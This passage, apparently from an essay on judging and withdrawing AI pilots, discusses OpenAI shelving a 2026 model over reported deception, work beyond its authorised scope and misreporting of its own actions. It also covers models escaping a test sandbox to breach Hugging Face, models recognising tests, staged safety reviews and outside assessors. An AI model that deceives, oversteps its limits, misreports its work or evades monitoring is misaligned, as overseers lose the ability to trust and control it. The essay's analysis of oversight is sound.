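OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra belongs in the top right cell. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at doing tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release it.

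OpenAI shelved a new model that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

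Greater ability doesn't offset these faults and may make them worse. A model that works for hours without help has more chances to exceed its instructions, and if it also misreports what it did, people will take longer to notice.

#### Reviews between stages

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out new rules for moving a model forward. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model goes from research to use by employees and then to release, and that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move.

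The stage in which employees use the model is a pilot, because they do real work with it and OpenAI uses what it learns to decide on release. It is also much riskier than the research stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees have the model, OpenAI relies more on the model behaving as intended, so it tests for that before giving them access.

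Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of a dangerous tendency. A sound model passes the tests 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 60% of the time because it sometimes recognises that it is in a test. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 7%, while a failure raises it to 47%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem of test awareness. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company has also begun to test models in realistic conversations. More realistic tests should make a pass more informative, because a model is less likely to recognise them as tests.

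#### Whether OpenAI moved its goalposts

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds, after an Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. It also reports new monitoring that has a computing overhead of about 20%. A company invites suspicion when it rewrites a threshold just as its product approaches it.

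The changes OpenAI has announced since then mostly make its rules stricter. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It also accepted slower releases. But a company can require more documentation while loosening its thresholds. Outsiders could judge the rewrite if OpenAI published the old and new thresholds side by side, with its recent models' scores on each.

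### Withdrawing for lack of benefit and withdrawing for harm

An organisation that withdraws a system because it isn't useful doesn't need to hurry. The council could let its licence run to the end of the contract, and let the few caseworkers who like the assistant keep it if their use of it justifies the cost. It needs to tell only its staff and the supplier. A newer version, a lower price or a different workflow would be a good reason to reconsider it.

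Hospitals make many withdrawals of this kind. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports on tools that health systems dropped because patients ignored them or because Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, had made them redundant. They include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI cameras for detecting falls at Renown. A tool that Epic has made redundant may work well, but it has to outperform a feature the hospital already has, which is harder than improving on having no tool at all.

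Withdrawal for harm should be immediate. If the assistant has disclosed one tenant's medical history, the council should switch it off, search the letters it has already sent, and save the drafts and logs. It should also tell the people affected, any regulator with a right to know, and other councils that use the same product. The council should not restart the assistant because the licence has become cheaper, but only once it knows what caused the disclosure and has evidence that the fix works.

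The two reasons also require different amounts of evidence. Managers can wait for a precise estimate before giving up on a benefit, because waiting costs only the licence fee. They should pause for a serious harm on much weaker evidence, because the harm may happen again while they collect more. A pause can be temporary. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October 2026 after pausing for less than two weeks to close a security gap.

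Organisations that withdraw a system should state the true reason. Suppliers and managers would often rather describe a withdrawal as a budget decision, but if a council cites the price to conceal a disclosure, the next buyer is left to discover the problem.

### Who should decide when the developer judges its own pilot

The people who ran a pilot usually know the most about it, but they have a strong interest in a good result, and suppliers have an even stronger one. When either decides to stop anyway, outsiders can give the decision a lot of weight. OpenAI gave up a planned launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so its finding of a problem is credible. Its decision to release a model is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the company earns money from releases.

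OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) keeps the final decision inside the company. An internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The advisers and the leadership therefore both work for a company whose revenue depends on the decision.

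In November 2026 OpenAI added outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These are the right subjects, because an assessor who can't publish an unwelcome finding, or who hopes for a job at the company, adds little. But if the company's leadership can still overrule the assessors' findings in private, those findings are only advice.

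For an ordinary purchase, the council can divide the work so that no one marks their own project:

- The manager whose staff will use the assistant sets the smallest effect that matters, before the pilot.
- An analyst outside that manager's team, or from a neighbouring council, holds the data and runs the agreed analysis.
- A person responsible for data protection or safety can stop the pilot alone.
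- The supplier can comment on the findings and correct errors of fact, but has no vote and can't delay publication.

One person should be able to stop a pilot because of harm, but scaling it should require the agreement of the manager, the analyst and the safety officer. This makes it easier to stop a good system by mistake, which is usually the less serious error in a pilot because the council can start again the following month.

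A government may have to play the third role if the public bears a risk it can't opt out of. Utah's acne pilot partly works this way, since the company monitors its own system but needs the state's written approval to reduce physicians' checks. A sound approval depends on good data, so the state would be in a stronger position if its own reviewers, or a university's, sampled the cases and looked for errors.
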